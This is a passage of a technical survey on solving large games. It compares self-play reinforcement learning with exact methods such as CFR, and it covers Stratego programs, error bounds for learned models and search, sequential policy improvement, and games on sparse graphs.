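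They used this software to compare seven deep learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. The others included one each based on fictitious play, PSRO and CFR. Researchers had developed these because they expected ordinary self-play to fail, but none outperformed the general-purpose methods and most did much worse. The general-purpose methods did best with a strong bonus for randomising, with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, which may explain why earlier comparisons found these methods weak. The bonus works like the regularisation that stops learners from spiralling in matching pennies.

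Rudolph and colleagues emphasise that their comparison has limits. Four of the five games are similar, each training run lasted only ten million steps, and newer variants of the losing algorithms might do better. They also expected this result and tuned all the algorithms themselves, though they published every run.

Their paper also allows a rough comparison between exact and learned solutions of the same games. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, a version of CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in a version of dark Hex after 512 rounds. Magnetic mirror descent with a neural network reached about 0.14 and 0.20, but these figures come from trained adversaries, so the true values could be higher. CFR can therefore be hundreds of times more accurate when a table fits in memory. Using a table does not ensure this accuracy, since tabular fictitious play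 was still at 0.10 and 0.19 after the same number of rounds.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of game states at about $10^{535}$, which is far too many for any exact method.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, penalises moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the game easier to solve. It then finds an approximate solution, makes that the new reference and repeats. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the top three on the online platform Gravon. Lopatka's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* gives win rates of 97% against other programs and 84% against human experts. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash's play converges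 to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. But DeepNash's neural network only approximates the method behind that claim, and win rates against particular opponents can't confirm it.

Top human Stratego players remained stronger than programs until Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduces both together. When the researchers reduced regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

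The match was a harder test than an ordinary tournament because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and Ataraxos did not adapt to his play. But playing 20 games against one person is a much smaller search for weaknesses than training an adversary, so the result establishes superhuman strength but doesn't put an upper limit on exploitability.

Similar methods work in faster games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy gradient self-play to train a program for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

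### Solving a smaller or learned model

Several methods combine exact computation with learning or approximation, and each keeps part of the guarantee. One is to solve a simplified model exactly. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, but in any state and for any joint action it may assign up to a fraction $\tau$ of the probability to the wrong next states. It then misjudges the value of any strategies by at most

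$$\frac{\gamma\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and no player can gain more than twice this amount by deviating from the model's equilibrium in the real game. With $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.18 on a scale where payoffs can reach 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 19.8 on a scale of 100.

A neural network trained to predict transitions usually has a small average error on its training data, but an opponent can steer play towards the states where its predictions are wrong. Simplifying the game by hand has a similar weakness. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reduces poker to at most nine actions at each decision, based on typical bet sizes. An equilibrium of that smaller game guarantees nothing against other bets.

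### Searching with learned values

Another option is to search ahead from the current state and use a network to estimate the values where the search stops. In a zero-sum game with visible states, suppose that these estimates are within $e$ of the true values everywhere. A player who applies Shapley's operator $H$ times to them before solving the current stage game falls short of the game's value by at most

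$$\frac{2\gamma^{H+1} e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, this bound is 1.8 without extra lookahead, 0.63 with ten steps and 0.08 with 30. But a full search quickly becomes infeasible, because with five actions per player there are already about $10^{14}$ ways to play the next ten steps. Programs like KataGo therefore explore only promising moves, and the bound no longer applies. KataGo's estimates were also badly wrong for ring-shaped groups, so $e$ was large in the positions the adversary steered KataGo into.

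Search is more complicated with hidden information because a player has to consider every state the opponent might be in. The 2020 poker program treats the probabilities of all possible hands as part of the state. That is feasible in Texas hold'em, where a player can have 1,326 different hands, but not in Stratego, which has over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces. Ataraxos instead uses a second network to guess the opponent's pieces, plays out about 1,000 continuations, and makes one more learning update for the current move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents a different search method, which reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

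### Improving one agent at a time

For teams with a shared payoff, Bertsekas developed a form of policy iteration in which the agents choose in sequence. The first agent picks its best action assuming the others will follow their old strategies. Each later agent does the same, but accounts for the new choices of the agents before it. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 options per state instead of 9,765,625.

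If the agents evaluate their options exactly, no choice lowers the team's expected payoff, so the new joint strategy is at least as good as the old one from every state. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, but not always the best one. For example, in the stag hunt with shared rewards, it can stop with every agent hunting hare. If the agents have different payoffs, one agent's improvement can make another worse off, and the guarantee no longer holds.

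### Sparse interactions

In many large games, each player directly affects only a few others, as when drivers respond mainly to nearby cars. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, represent players as points on a graph and connect those who interact. They assume that each player's payoff is smooth and strongly concave in that player's own actions, and that changes in the neighbours' actions have a limited effect on the player's best response. These assumptions make the best-response map a contraction.

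The game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the influence of one player on another shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. If every link halved the influence, it would fall to about a thousandth over ten links. One can therefore approximate each player's equilibrium action by solving a small game that includes only nearby players. These local solutions form an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the neighbourhoods grow. For a line of 1,000 players, with neighbourhoods that extend ten links on each side, each local game has at most 21 players.

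These assumptions exclude many of the games in which finding or choosing an equilibrium is hard. The stag hunt has three equilibria, so no game that contains it as a separate part can satisfy the contraction condition.
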